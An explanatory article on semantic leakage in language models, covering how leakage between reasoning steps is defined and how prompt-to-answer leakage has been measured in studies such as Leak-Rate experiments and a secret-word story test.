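# Semantic leakage between reasoning steps in language models, and how it differs from repetition and copying

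## What does it mean for one reasoning step to leak into another?

Semantic leakage between reasoning steps occurs when the meaning of one part of a language model's written reasoning influences a later part that doesn't logically depend on it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model starts with a sum about a beekeeper and, several lines later, uses jars of honey to illustrate an unrelated fact about odd numbers. The mention of the beekeeper probably influenced the choice of honey. The arithmetic may still be correct, but a reader who treats the written reasoning as a record of which steps depend on which will see a link that isn't in the logic.

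Most direct measurements of semantic leakage are of leakage from a prompt into its answer, rather than from one reasoning step into another. Applying the idea to reasoning steps takes some care, and it helps to start with how a model writes them.

### How a model writes

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It processes the user's prompt and everything it has already written, gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and picks the next token at random, where higher-scoring tokens are more likely to be chosen. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

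The raw score is a logit. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the arithmetic for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The model's last internal state at the current position is a long list of numbers. Multiplying it by a column of weights that belongs to a particular token yields that token's logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

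P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. For example, if "apples" has a logit of 3 and "honey" has a logit of 1, "apples" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Raising the logit of "honey" by 2 makes the two words equally likely. Earlier text can therefore influence the output by changing the logits modestly, without forcing any particular word, and the effect will show in some runs and not in others.

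Attention heads carry information from the earlier text to the current position. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), each head assigns weights to the internal states at the positions up to and including the current one, uses those weights to combine information from them, and adds the result to the current state. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the heads to routers because they move information between positions, and other layers then process it. Information moves only forward, so a later step cannot alter an earlier one. The weights come from learned scores, and no separate part of the mechanism checks whether the sentence being written logically depends on the passage a head is drawing from.

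A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a sequence of thinking tokens that lets the model spend extra computation on the task. The model generates the trace one token at a time, as it does any other text, so every sentence becomes input for the sentences after it.

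A reasoning step is a sentence or short passage of the trace that does one thing, such as a calculation or a check. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) use the single sentence as their unit, arguing that sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. They sort sentences into eight kinds, including planning, recalling a fact, computing and self-checking. On hard mathematics problems, their model's traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Near the end of such a trace, the model has well over a hundred earlier steps in its context, and the sentence it is writing presumably needs only a few of them.

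To compare steps by meaning, we can use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors a and b as a·b / (|a||b|). It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the sentences that Bogdan and colleagues compared, the median similarity was 0.8, probably because sentences about mathematics share so much subject matter. A similarity of 0.8 between two steps is therefore not a sign of leakage unless it is higher than the similarity in some comparison text.

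### One invented trace, four later steps

The following trace is invented. A user asks a model to do two things: work out a week's pay for any worker it likes, at 30 hours and $14 an hour, and then, as a separate matter, show with an example that two odd numbers add up to an even one. The model's first step reads: "Say she is a beekeeper; 30 hours at $14 an hour gives her $420 for the week." The user named no trade, so the beekeeper comes from the trace and not from the prompt. (Had the prompt mentioned her, any honey further down could have come straight from there.)

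Some lines later the model turns to its second task. The table gives four versions of what it might write.

| The later step | Relation to the first step |
|---|---|
| "Four weeks at $420 a week come to $1,680." | Legitimate use |
| "30 hours at $14 an hour gives her $420 for the week." | Verbatim repetition |
| "So thirty hours' work, paid at fourteen dollars each, earns the beekeeper 420 dollars." | Restatement |
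| "Take 7 jars of honey and 5 jars of honey: 12 jars, an even number." | Semantic leakage |

The version with $1,680 makes sense only if the user's second request changes, for example to a question about what the worker earns in four weeks. Whether the use is legitimate depends on the task as much as on the wording, so the same sentence would be wrong as an answer to the question about odd numbers.

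Repeating an earlier step keeps its wording, while restating it changes the wording. Neither is necessarily a fault, since a model that checks its work will often go back over a result before relying on it. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise excludes necessary restatement and limited emphasis when grading models' final replies, not their traces, for needless repetition.

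The honey jars are different because only the subject carries over from the first step. That step contains neither "honey" nor "jars", and the sum 7 + 5 = 12 doesn't depend on the wage. Apples or bare numbers would have worked just as well.

### A definition in three conditions

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, introduced the term for prompts, defining semantic leakage as an "undue influence" of the meaning of words in the prompt on what the model writes. For two steps of one trace, "undue" can be broken down further. An earlier step leaks into a later one when three things hold:

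1. **Need.** The later step does not need the earlier one. It could do its job just as well if the earlier step were missing or concerned something else.
2. **Influence.** The content of the later step changes when the meaning of the earlier step changes and the rest of the text stays the same.
3. **Wording.** Words that the later step reuses from the earlier one do not account for the change.

An earlier step influences a later one if changing the earlier step would change what the model is likely to write in the later one. To test this, we can replace the beekeeper with a plumber, keep everything else the same, and have the model write the odd-number example again. If honey appears just as often, the beekeeper isn't the reason, since jars of honey are a plausible thing to count anyway. The model samples its tokens at random, so we need many runs of each version. If honey appears in 30 of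 100 runs with the beekeeper and 2 of 100 with the plumber (invented figures again), the beekeeper's estimated influence is 28 percentage points. We still can't be certain that any particular mention of honey leaked from the earlier step.

Bogdan and colleagues built a measure of this form for real traces. They take the probability that a later sentence, or one with the same meaning, occurs when a given earlier sentence is present. They then subtract the probability that it occurs when the model has written something with a different meaning in place of the earlier sentence. The result includes every kind of influence, even legitimate use, so a high value alone cannot show leakage.

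The wording condition rules out both verbatim repetition and the reuse of individual words. If the later step had counted "7 beekeepers and 5 beekeepers", a tendency to repeat earlier words, regardless of their meaning, could explain it. "7 bees and 5 bees" is borderline because "beekeeper" may be split into several tokens, one of them "bee".

Restatement is harder to distinguish from leakage. A reworded wage calculation would change if the original calculation changed, and it can use entirely new words. But it isn't leakage, because a restatement needs the step it restates, even when the rest of the trace doesn't need the restatement.

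Need is also the hardest of the three to judge. With enough runs and a list of shared words, a researcher can measure influence and wording, but need depends on what the task requires, and most tasks leave a lot open. A teacher may deliberately use bees throughout a lesson so that the class doesn't have to adjust to a new setting. The sums don't require bees, but it would be odd to call their influence undue. Gonen and colleagues had the same difficulty with prompts. They grant that the behaviour "might be seen as subjective", though they consider their own cases beyond debate, and they hold that its effects are not necessarily good or bad. In one of their subtler examples, the model makes a man who likes green a landscape architect. The colour may have leaked, but people who like green may also be somewhat fonder of gardens than other people, which would make the guess a reasonable inference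 from weak evidence.

Long traces add another difficulty because a step can depend on an earlier one without using a number or fact from it. Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt affected the final answer more than sentences that carried out a calculation. A step may therefore depend on an earlier plan that it never mentions.

The available methods also don't agree closely on which steps depend on which. Bogdan and colleagues used two. In one, they rewrote a sentence and observed what followed. In the other, they blocked all attention to the sentence and recorded how far the logits of later tokens moved. The rewriting method picks up effects that travel through intermediate steps, while the blocking method is meant to pick up direct ones. Across 20 traces from one model, the two sets of scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.20, on a scale where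 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For sentences fewer than five apart, it rose to 0.34. They consider this substantial, given that the methods capture partly different things and the rewriting scores are noisy. That is a fair defence of the methods, but it is weak grounds for concluding that step 90 did not need step 12, especially since both methods measure influence rather than need. It is safer to choose tasks where we know beforehand whether one step needs another, as with a beekeeper's wages and the sum of two odd numbers.

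### The precedent in human psychology

Psychologists have studied a related effect in people, called semantic priming, since Meyer and Schvaneveldt's *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words* (1971). In that study, 12 high-school students saw two strings of letters at a time and judged whether both were words. They took 855 milliseconds on average to say yes to associated pairs such as BREAD and BUTTER, and 940 to unassociated pairs such as BREAD and DOCTOR, even though the task did not require them to compare meanings. In *Semantic priming without association*, Lucas (2000) pointed out that the early studies drew their pairs from lists of words that people produce in response to one another, so the effect might have come from habitual pairings rather than meaning. She pooled 26 studies that had tried to remove such pairings and found a priming effect of 0.26 standard deviations, about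 half the 0.51 for associated pairs. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) found priming in data from 25,163 participants in 19 languages. The parallel with language models is limited, because priming experiments time a person's response to a word the experimenter supplies, while leakage concerns which words a model produces.

### Other things that go by the name of leakage

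Research on reasoning traces uses "leakage" for at least three other things. The most common is the exposure of private data. Green and colleagues told eight reasoning models to put placeholders in their traces instead of personal details, but between 19% and 78% of the traces, depending on the model, still contained private data. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer in 3% to 49% of complete replies. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) uses the phrase "semantic leakage" for a model revealing sensitive facts about a person, some of them pieced together from harmless public ones. Leakage can also refer to revealing the solution to a problem. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) defines answer leakage as the earliest segment of a trace that explicitly reveals the answer. Finally, Wang and colleagues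 use "chain-of-thought leakage" to mean that drafts, self-corrections or other thinking aloud appear in the reply the user sees, while *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses the same expression for private data. In each sense, particular content (a person's age, the solution, a stretch of working) appears in a place or at a time that matters to the researcher. The honey jars reveal no such content, so they would not count as leakage in any of these studies.

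## How is semantic leakage from a prompt to an answer measured?

Researchers usually measure semantic leakage by having a model finish the same sentence with and without an irrelevant concept in front of it, then checking which ending is closer in meaning to the concept. Gonen and colleagues introduced this method in 2024, and their study appeared at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025. They and later researchers put the concept in the prompt and looked for its effect in the answer, but none of them examined a reasoning trace.

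In their best-known example, the prompt is "He likes yellow. He works as a", and OpenAI's GPT-4o continues with "school bus driver". For a man who likes ants, the model gave ant-covered chocolate as his favourite food. It gave "Stayin' Alive" as a doctor's favourite song, perhaps because of the title, or because first-aid instructors use the song to time chest compressions. Idioms can also leak their literal meaning. When a woman "got cold feet" before speaking, GPT-4o wrote that she stayed at home the next day with a hurt ankle.

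Gonen and colleagues call such an influence "undue" when the answer is more closely related to the prompt than we would expect in natural text, which presumably means text written by people. Their measurement, however, compares the model's answer with another answer by the same model, not with natural text.

### The prompts and the models

The test set has 109 handwritten prompts, with concepts such as colours, animals, foods, occupations, idioms and names that are also words (Cedar, Ocean). Each prompt has a control, which is usually just the unfinished sentence. For example, the control for "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" is "His favorite food is". The controls for some longer prompts keep more of the text. In one prompt, a girl goes on a field trip to the zoo and her sister receives a shirt with a print on it. The control leaves out only "to the zoo".

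Gonen and colleagues tested 13 models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, and ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The Llama models came in five pairs, each with a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. These models are now outdated, as the newest GPT version in the study dates from May 2024.

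Gonen and colleagues ran each prompt ten times, where possible, at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The model divides every logit by the temperature before it turns the logits into probabilities. In the earlier example, "apples" was about 7 times as likely as "honey" at a temperature of 1. The ratio becomes about 55 at 0.5 and about 4 at 1.5. At 0 the model always takes the top-scoring token. They kept each answer only up to its first full stop, because the Llama models tended to continue with unrelated sentences after that.

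### Leak-Rate

Each answer was scored by its similarity to the concept ("koalas"), measured in three ways. BERTScore matches the tokens of the two texts using vectors that depend on context. The other two measures are the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings, one using SentenceBERT and the other using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

Each pair of answers then gets a score s. The test answer is the one written with the concept in the prompt.

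- s = 1 if sim(concept, test answer) > sim(concept, control answer)
- s = 0 if sim(concept, test answer) < sim(concept, control answer)
- s = 0.5 if the two are equal

Leak-Rate is the average of s over all pairs, as a percentage. Suppose there are ten pairs. The test answer is closer to the concept in seven and further away in two, and the answers are identical in one. The Leak-Rate is then (7 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.5) / 10, or 75%. If the concept made no difference, we would expect about 50%, since each answer would be closer about half the time.

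The formula uses only the direction of each difference. Suppose that in all seven of those pairs, similarity rose from 0.30 to 0.31 for one model and from 0.10 to 0.80 for another. Both would have a Leak-Rate of 75%, although the first model's answers would look normal and the second's would be full of references to koalas. Leak-Rate therefore estimates how often a concept pulls the answer toward it, but doesn't measure how strongly it does so.

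A Leak-Rate of 75% suggests that roughly half the pairs leak, not 75% of them. This estimate assumes that a share p of the pairs leak and always score 1, while the rest average 0.5. The Leak-Rate L is then p + (1 − p)/2, so p = 2L − 1. The assumption is crude, because the similarity measure can miss a faint leak, but the estimate is a better first reading than the raw percentage.

### What the 13 models did

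Every model scored above 50% on every measure, with scores from 61.2% to 85.5%. The table covers the three GPT models and the four Llama 3 models, with scores averaged over runs and temperatures.

| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 70.4 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 69.6 | 65.9 | 75.5 |
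| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 78.1 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 71.6 | 68.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 76.3 | 71.2 | 77.3 |

The choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o's three figures are almost 15 points apart, while under BERTScore alone all 13 models fall within about 11 points of each other. By the rough formula above, GPT-4o leaked in 41% to 70% of pairs, depending on the measure. GPT-4o is the leakiest GPT model on every measure except the OpenAI embeddings. Gonen and colleagues suspect that something in how OpenAI trained both GPT-4o and the embeddings may be confusing the result.

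The differences from 50% are statistically significant (p < 10⁻¹⁰⁰). But the researchers picked concepts with clear associations so that leakage would be likely and detectable. The rates therefore measure how these models respond to prompts designed to provoke leakage, not how often it happens in ordinary use.

The instruction-tuned model leaked more than its base model in all five Llama pairs, on all three measures. The difference under BERTScore was significant for every pair except the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Gonen and colleagues guess that instruction tuning rewards leaking answers because they seem less generic and more informative, but they didn't test this. The Llama models also leaked most at a temperature of 0, which suggests that the associated word was often the model's most probable output and that random sampling is not the main cause of leakage.

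Two native English speakers who didn't know the purpose of the study then judged 109 pairs of answers from GPT-4o and 109 from the larger instruction-tuned Llama 3. For each pair, they said which answer was more related to the concept, or chose "neither". For Llama, their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, below the automatic figures of 71.2% to 77.3%. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two annotators' judgements was 0.68, compared with 0.39 between the annotators and BERTScore.

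The automatic measure is about right overall but is a poor guide to any one pair. I would also be careful with the 0.68 figure, because its meaning depends on what the annotators were agreeing on.

The evaluators judged which text was more related to a word, but they were not asked whether the relation was undue, which is the part of the definition people are most likely to disagree about.

Translating the prompts into Chinese and Hebrew made little difference to leakage. Gonen and colleagues also made mixed prompts, with the concept in Chinese or Hebrew and the unfinished sentence in English. By human judgement, GPT-4o's Leak-Rate was between 70.6% and 78.4% in the four settings. Llama's was 66.5% in Chinese and 61.5% in the Chinese-English mix, and its Hebrew was too poor to evaluate. The automatic measures did badly here. For GPT-4o's Chinese answers, the OpenAI embeddings gave 80.8%,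 but SentenceBERT gave 48.9%, close to the 50% that indicates no leakage. SentenceBERT probably scored low because this version was trained mostly on English. A Leak-Rate near 50% can therefore mean that the embedding model missed the leakage.

### Where repetition enters

An answer that repeats "koalas" will be very similar to "koalas", so repetition can raise the Leak-Rate even when no association is involved. To reduce this effect, Gonen and colleagues removed the repeated part when a model repeated the prompt before answering.

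Longer answers needed more cleaning before scoring. The researchers had GPT-4o write stories about children with 23 different names, including Coral, whose story is set in a seaside town with crabs, dolphins and a basket for seashells. They deleted the name wherever it appeared, even as a common noun, and the Leak-Rates were still 78.7%, 60.9% and 76.1% (in the same order as the table). They also asked for recipes to make in a pan of a given colour, and the prompt with a blue pan produced blueberry pancakes. They deleted phrases such as "blue pan" but left the colour word elsewhere, since the "red" in "red pepper" may be a leak while the "red" in "red pan" is part of the answer. The Leak-Rates for recipes were 74%, 58% and 74%. With five colours and ten recipes each, 58% is 29 out of 50, which chance could easily produce.

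None of this removes the concept word from ordinary short answers. In one answer, a friend of someone named Mercedes collects Mercedes cars, and in another, the ant-lover's chocolate is "ant-covered". Both count fully toward Leak-Rate, although a model that only tended to reuse earlier words (contextual entrainment) could produce them too. Gonen and colleagues concede that partial repetition may cause some answers to be wrongly counted as leakage, and they rely on the human evaluation to address this. But the annotators saw the same answers and would also have found "ant-covered chocolate" closer to "ants". Dropping every answer that contains the concept word and recalculating the rate would be more informative. A stricter option is to keep the word out of the output, as Holtzman and West (2026) did with secret words in *Can You Keep a Secret?*.

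### Smaller models

In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) investigated whether small models leak less because they have learned fewer associations, and repetition turned out to matter a good deal. Smilga tested four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the largest in a compressed version, at a temperature of 0.5 and with answers of at most ten tokens. The tests used the original 109 prompts and 720 new ones about colour. In 330 of the new prompts, a colour comes before something that isn't a colour ("He likes red. He works as a", to which the 7B model added "firefighter"). In another 330, a colour comes before a second colour, and in the last 60, a name or idiom such as "rose-colored glasses" comes before a colour.

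| Model size | Original prompts, BERTScore | Original prompts, SentenceBERT | Colour prompts, BERTScore | Colour prompts, SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 69.3 | 77.5 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| 1.5B | 75.2 | 79.4 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| 3B | 83.0 | 73.9 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B | 74.8 | 80.6 | 73.4 | 66.4 |

The smallest model has the lowest rate in three of the four columns, and the 3B model has the highest in three. Smilga concludes that leakage tends to grow with model size, though not steadily. But the 3B model often repeated the colour in the prompt. Given a cake with tangerine orange icing, it made the candles tangerine orange too. On prompts that ask for a second colour, its Leak-Rates were 84.4% and 86.9%, compared with 58.4% and 62.5% for the 7B model. On prompts where the answer isn't a colour, its rates were unremarkable, at 70.5% and 73.8%. Smilga attributes most of the 3B model's high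 score to repetition, but notes that some repetition is justified. If a house was painted green and someone then sees "a green house", the model is referring to the same house.

A low Leak-Rate can mean that a model ignores irrelevant material or that it barely responds to the earlier sentence at all, and the metric does not distinguish between the two. The smallest model scored low because it barely responded. It wrote that she saw a tree in the yard whether the house was charcoal black, emerald green, chestnut brown or coral orange. If the control answer is also a tree in the yard, each pair is a tie and the Leak-Rate is exactly 50%. The 7B model wrote a different ending for each colour, including "ghostly figure" for black.

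Smilga also found higher peak Leak-Rates for Qwen than Gonen and colleagues had found for GPT and Llama, such as 80.6% against 71.7% under SentenceBERT. These results can't safely be compared, because Leak-Rates are comparable only when the embedding method and the prompts are the same. The two studies used different SentenceBERT models, and Smilga had to reconstruct the concepts and controls by hand.

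A later study, *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (Köprü, Mashal and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite trend in another family of models. It mainly examined mood, for instance whether "I lost my keys on the way here" makes the ending of "Her passion is" gloomier, but it also calculated ordinary Leak-Rates for 12 Llama and Qwen models. On its handwritten prompts, the rate for base Llama models fell from 83% at 1 billion parameters to 69% at 8 billion. The study also complicates the finding about instruction tuning. On the handwritten prompts, the instruction-tuned model leaked less than its base model in four of six pairs, but on automatically generated prompts it leaked more in five pairs and tied in the sixth. The effects of model size and instruction tuning on leakage therefore remain unsettled.

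### Is a control with no concept enough?

The prompt "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" has one more sentence than "His favorite food is". The added sentence mentions koalas, but it also makes the prompt longer, introduces the topic of animals and includes something the person likes. Any of these differences could change the answer.

Most such changes shouldn't matter much, because there is no obvious reason an extra sentence would push the answer toward koalas in particular. The form of the answer is more of a worry, since a longer or chattier answer has more words that might resemble the concept. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave conversational replies in roughly a third of cases, such as a remark that horses don't eat the way humans do. They gave that model a stricter instruction to write only the missing words.

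Köprü and colleagues raise a different objection, that comparing a single word with a sentence is ill-defined because the two may not occupy comparable parts of the embedding space. This seems less damaging to Leak-Rate because both similarities in a pair involve the same concept word, so a constant mismatch cancels out. The mismatch could still distort the result when the two answers differ in form, for instance when one is a single word and the other a clause.

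With a bare control, we also can't tell whether the koala mattered or whether any animal would have had the same effect. To find out, we need to replace the koala with another animal, as in "He likes cows", just as we replaced the beekeeper with a plumber in the invented trace. If the answer is still eucalyptus leaves, the koala wasn't responsible. It is unclear which control Chen and colleagues used in their Leak-Rate experiment. Their main text describes the bare sentence, while their appendix describes replacing "koalas" with "animals" but prints the bare sentence as the example.

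Their second experiment has a clearer design, and it measures the size of the effect. They gave four base models a sentence such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and added up the probabilities of female words (such as "She") and male words (such as "He") as the next token. The control was "Someone was walking down the street". The shift is the change in the log-odds:

ΔLOR = log [P(female) / P(male)] with the concept − log [P(female) / P(male)] in the control

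They reversed the sign for concepts with a male stereotype, so that a positive number always meant a shift toward the stereotype. The average was 0.66, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9 if the logarithms are natural. When the person shopped at the store instead of walking past it (with "Someone shopped at some store" as the control), the average was 0.81, or about 2.2 times the odds.

Chen and colleagues also tested 21 concepts with no gender stereotype, such as a coffee shop, which would produce no shift if the control were ideal. In the walking-past version, these concepts moved the models toward female words by 0.11 to 0.23. In the version where the person takes part, the shift ranged from −0.07 to 0.48, and the model at 0.48 had an average stereotype shift of only 0.76. They point out that this offset cancels when female and male concepts are averaged, but it shows how much a control's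 wording can contribute to the measured shift even when researchers try to match it.

Other studies have come close to a better control for Leak-Rate. Köprü and colleagues wrote a neutral sentence for each prompt, such as "I walked down the hallway", about as long as the happy and sad ones. But they compared all three with the bare prompt instead of using the neutral version as the baseline. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) used both an empty control and an unrelated sentence. They tested whether a model that has just read "gave a toy to a man" is more likely to use the same grammatical construction in the next sentence. They measured shared words and similarity of meaning separately, and found that completions that copied the construction also shared more words with the earlier sentence and were closer to it in meaning. They don't claim that the grammar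 caused this, but an empty control can't rule it out.

The bare control is enough to show that adding a sentence about koalas tends to move answers toward koalas, but not how much of that movement is due to the meaning of the word "koala". A simple check on existing data would be to score the koala answers against an unrelated concept, such as violins. If they score higher than the control answers about as often for violins as for koalas, the extra sentence is inflating the score and the word's meaning has little effect.

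### What leakage signifies

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees leakage as a sign that language models associate patterns without understanding them. In *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs*, Marcus (2025) calls this "statistics without comprehension" and says he thinks many hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) come from the same kind of overgeneralisation. In his view, the models pick up indirect correlations between words "rather than concepts", and these don't even reflect real facts about the world, since doctors probably don't like the Bee Gees more than other people do. Terra Blevins, a co-author of the original study, gave a partly similar explanation to Beeker in *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*. She said that models learn by predicting the next word, so much of what they learn is surface-level, and concepts become entangled.

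The evidence on whether leakage comes from words or concepts is mixed. Idioms support Marcus, because having "cold feet" about a speech means being nervous, so the hurt ankle in the answer must come from the words and not from what the sentence means. Mixed-language prompts support the concept view instead. When "koala" is written in Chinese in an otherwise English prompt, GPT-4o still answers "eucalyptus leaves" in English, so the association doesn't depend on the English word "koala". Marcus could reasonably reply that translations also create correlations between words, but words correlated across languages are a lot like concepts.

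Smilga views leakage more favourably, arguing that it may help a text stay coherent. The small model that always put a tree in the yard leaked less, and its writing was duller as a result. Gonen and colleagues worry instead that leakage could make creative writing less original. They also mention that a strong association might override the relevant part of a question, but they don't regard leakage as good or bad in itself.

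One charitable explanation is that the model is building a profile of a person, since someone who likes yellow might enjoy driving a yellow bus. Chen and colleagues tested this with prompts that mention one person's tastes and then ask the model to complete a sentence about someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They used 246 concept prompts and nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. All nine still had Leak-Rates well above 50%, and four leaked more than they did when both sentences were about the same person. Chen and colleagues say that this rules out the profile explanation. It weakens that explanation, but it doesn't refute Smilga's argument about coherence, because a reader who sees the sentences about Henry and Michael together will also assume that the writer put them together for a reason.

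Leakage is harder to justify as coherence when the association is a stereotype. In the same study, a passing mention of something like a cosmetics store raised the share of answers that guessed the person was female from 14.2% to 34.8%. Walking past a shop is not evidence of a person's gender, and the guess could matter to that person.

The definition of "undue" refers to natural text, but none of these studies gave people the same unfinished sentences that produced the koala and school bus answers. A Leak-Rate of 77% would be hard to call undue if people who read "He likes yellow. He works as a" also wrote "school bus driver" unusually often, perhaps because the task feels like a word game. If they instead wrote "teacher" or "plumber" as often as they would without the mention of yellow, Marcus's reading would look much stronger.

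## Does a theme still show when its word never appears?

A theme often still shows when its word never appears, at least in long, open-ended writing. In May 2026, Holtzman and West gave language models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and had them write a story. No story contained the word, but for most models a reader could usually tell which of two stories went with the word. The secret was in the prompt and the stories were final outputs, so this is evidence of leakage from a prompt into a story, not between reasoning steps. Researchers have also banned words from reasoning traces, but those results are harder to interpret.

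Banning the word removes the problem that repetition causes for Leak-Rate. If readers can still match a story to "violin" when the word never appears in it, repetition can't explain the match. The clue must be in other words related to "violin" in meaning, such as "bow" and "strings".

However, the ban is itself an instruction about the concept, so a model may avoid anything connected with it. A story written under a ban can therefore drift toward the concept or away from it.

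### The secret-word experiment

Holtzman and West used 15 words: five concrete (umbrella, lighthouse, violin, cactus, telescope), five abstract (justice, patience, entropy, nostalgia, freedom) and five they call neutral (bracket, Tuesday, copper, margin, invoice). In the main condition, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before the user's message) contained one of the words and an instruction not to mention it or hint at it. The user then asked for a story of five to eight paragraphs. In other conditions, the model was given a word but not told to keep it secret, was given no word, or was told to avoid every theme and image someone might associate with the word.

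A second model, usually another copy of the one that wrote the stories, then read them. In one test, it had up to 20 guesses to name the secret word. The other test was a two-alternative forced choice, in which the model had to pick one of two stories, so random guessing scores 50%. Holtzman and West ran this test in two forms. In the discrimination form, both stories had a secret word, and the model had to say which one went with a given word, such as "violin". In the detection form, only one story had a secret word.

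Discrimination is a better test of meaning than Leak-Rate because its two prompts differ only in the secret word, whereas a Leak-Rate control usually lacks a whole sentence.

The main models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were used as a further check. The table gives discrimination scores for stories, and its last column shows how often the reader named the exact word when the writer had been told not to reveal it.

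| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid its themes | Word named, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

Some of the stories make the secret word obvious. When the word was "violin", Sonnet described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant, its wood still carrying a warm amber glow". When it was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. The reader named both words on the first guess.

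When the prompt gave the word with no secrecy instruction, four of the five main models scored 97–100%. Opus scored 78%, the same as when it had to keep the word secret. Holtzman and West treat this condition as equivalent to ordinary semantic leakage, which seems too generous. If a prompt says "Your word is 'violin'" and then asks for a story, writing about a violin is a sensible response, so much of that 97–100% is probably legitimate use. They also report that the secret word never appeared in any story under any condition, which is surprising when nothing discouraged the model from using it. If the word did appear in some of these stories, the reader's task would have been trivial.

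The condition in which the model must not reveal the word is a cleaner test, because the model then has no reason to write about violins. A story about almost anything else would have hidden the word better.

Moving the secret from the system prompt to the user's message raised every score. DeepSeek reached 93.6%, and GPT-5.4 went from 41.9% to 55.5%.

### Why a score below 50% carries information

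A reader that learns nothing from the stories will be right about half the time. To be wrong reliably, it has to be responding to something in them. Opus scored 25% when it had to avoid the secret's themes, so anyone who always picked the story that the reader rejected would have scored 75%. Since each answer is correct equally often in either position, the information that one choice gives about the right answer is, in bits,

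I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of correct choices. The formula gives 0 at 50% and 0.19 at both 25% and 75%. At GPT-5.4's 8.8% it gives 0.57, more than twice the 0.24 for Opus's 78.1%.

Psychologists use the same reasoning to catch people who fake a loss of memory or perception. In *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) explain that people with a real impairment score around chance, while people who deliberately avoid the right answers score below it. *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment* describes a version that investigators use on suspects who claim to know nothing about a crime. Suspects choose the wrong answers themselves, whereas in the story experiment the writer does the avoiding and this misleads a separate reader.

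That can happen when a reader compares two stories by models, one told to avoid the word "violin" and the other "cactus". The first story has no music in it, while the second leaves out only deserts and succulents and so may include music. Asked which story goes with "violin", the reader picks the second. In an extreme case, at least 10 of Sonnet's 15 avoidance stories were set in a lighthouse, but the one whose secret word was "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room.

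Flipping the answers only works if we know which way to flip them, and this was hard for the reader to judge. When Holtzman and West told the reader to look for topics the writer seemed to be avoiding, its score rose from 25% to 59.5% on Opus's stories and from 30.3% to 69.8% on Grok's, but only reached 34.3% on Sonnet's. Avoiding the themes made the exact word much harder to name. Across all seven models, the reader named it in 45 of 210 attempts when the writer was only told not to reveal it, and in 2 of 210 when the writer had to avoid its themes.

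I(p) measures influence, whether or not that influence is undue. A model told to write about something "completely unrelated" to violins has to take violins into account, so it follows the prompt by leaving music out of the story. By the definition used here, this influence is closer to legitimate use than to leakage, even though an outsider can detect it.

A score of 50% doesn't prove that nothing happened, either. Orthey and colleagues note that many people who fake an impairment avoid detection by answering at random. Stories could produce a similar score if the writing moves toward some words and away from others. When GPT-5.4 had to keep its word secret, the reader was right 41.9% of the time overall, but the rate was 100% for "entropy" and 86% for "justice", compared with 4% for "copper" and 0% for "bracket".

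### Fifteen stories behind 420 trials

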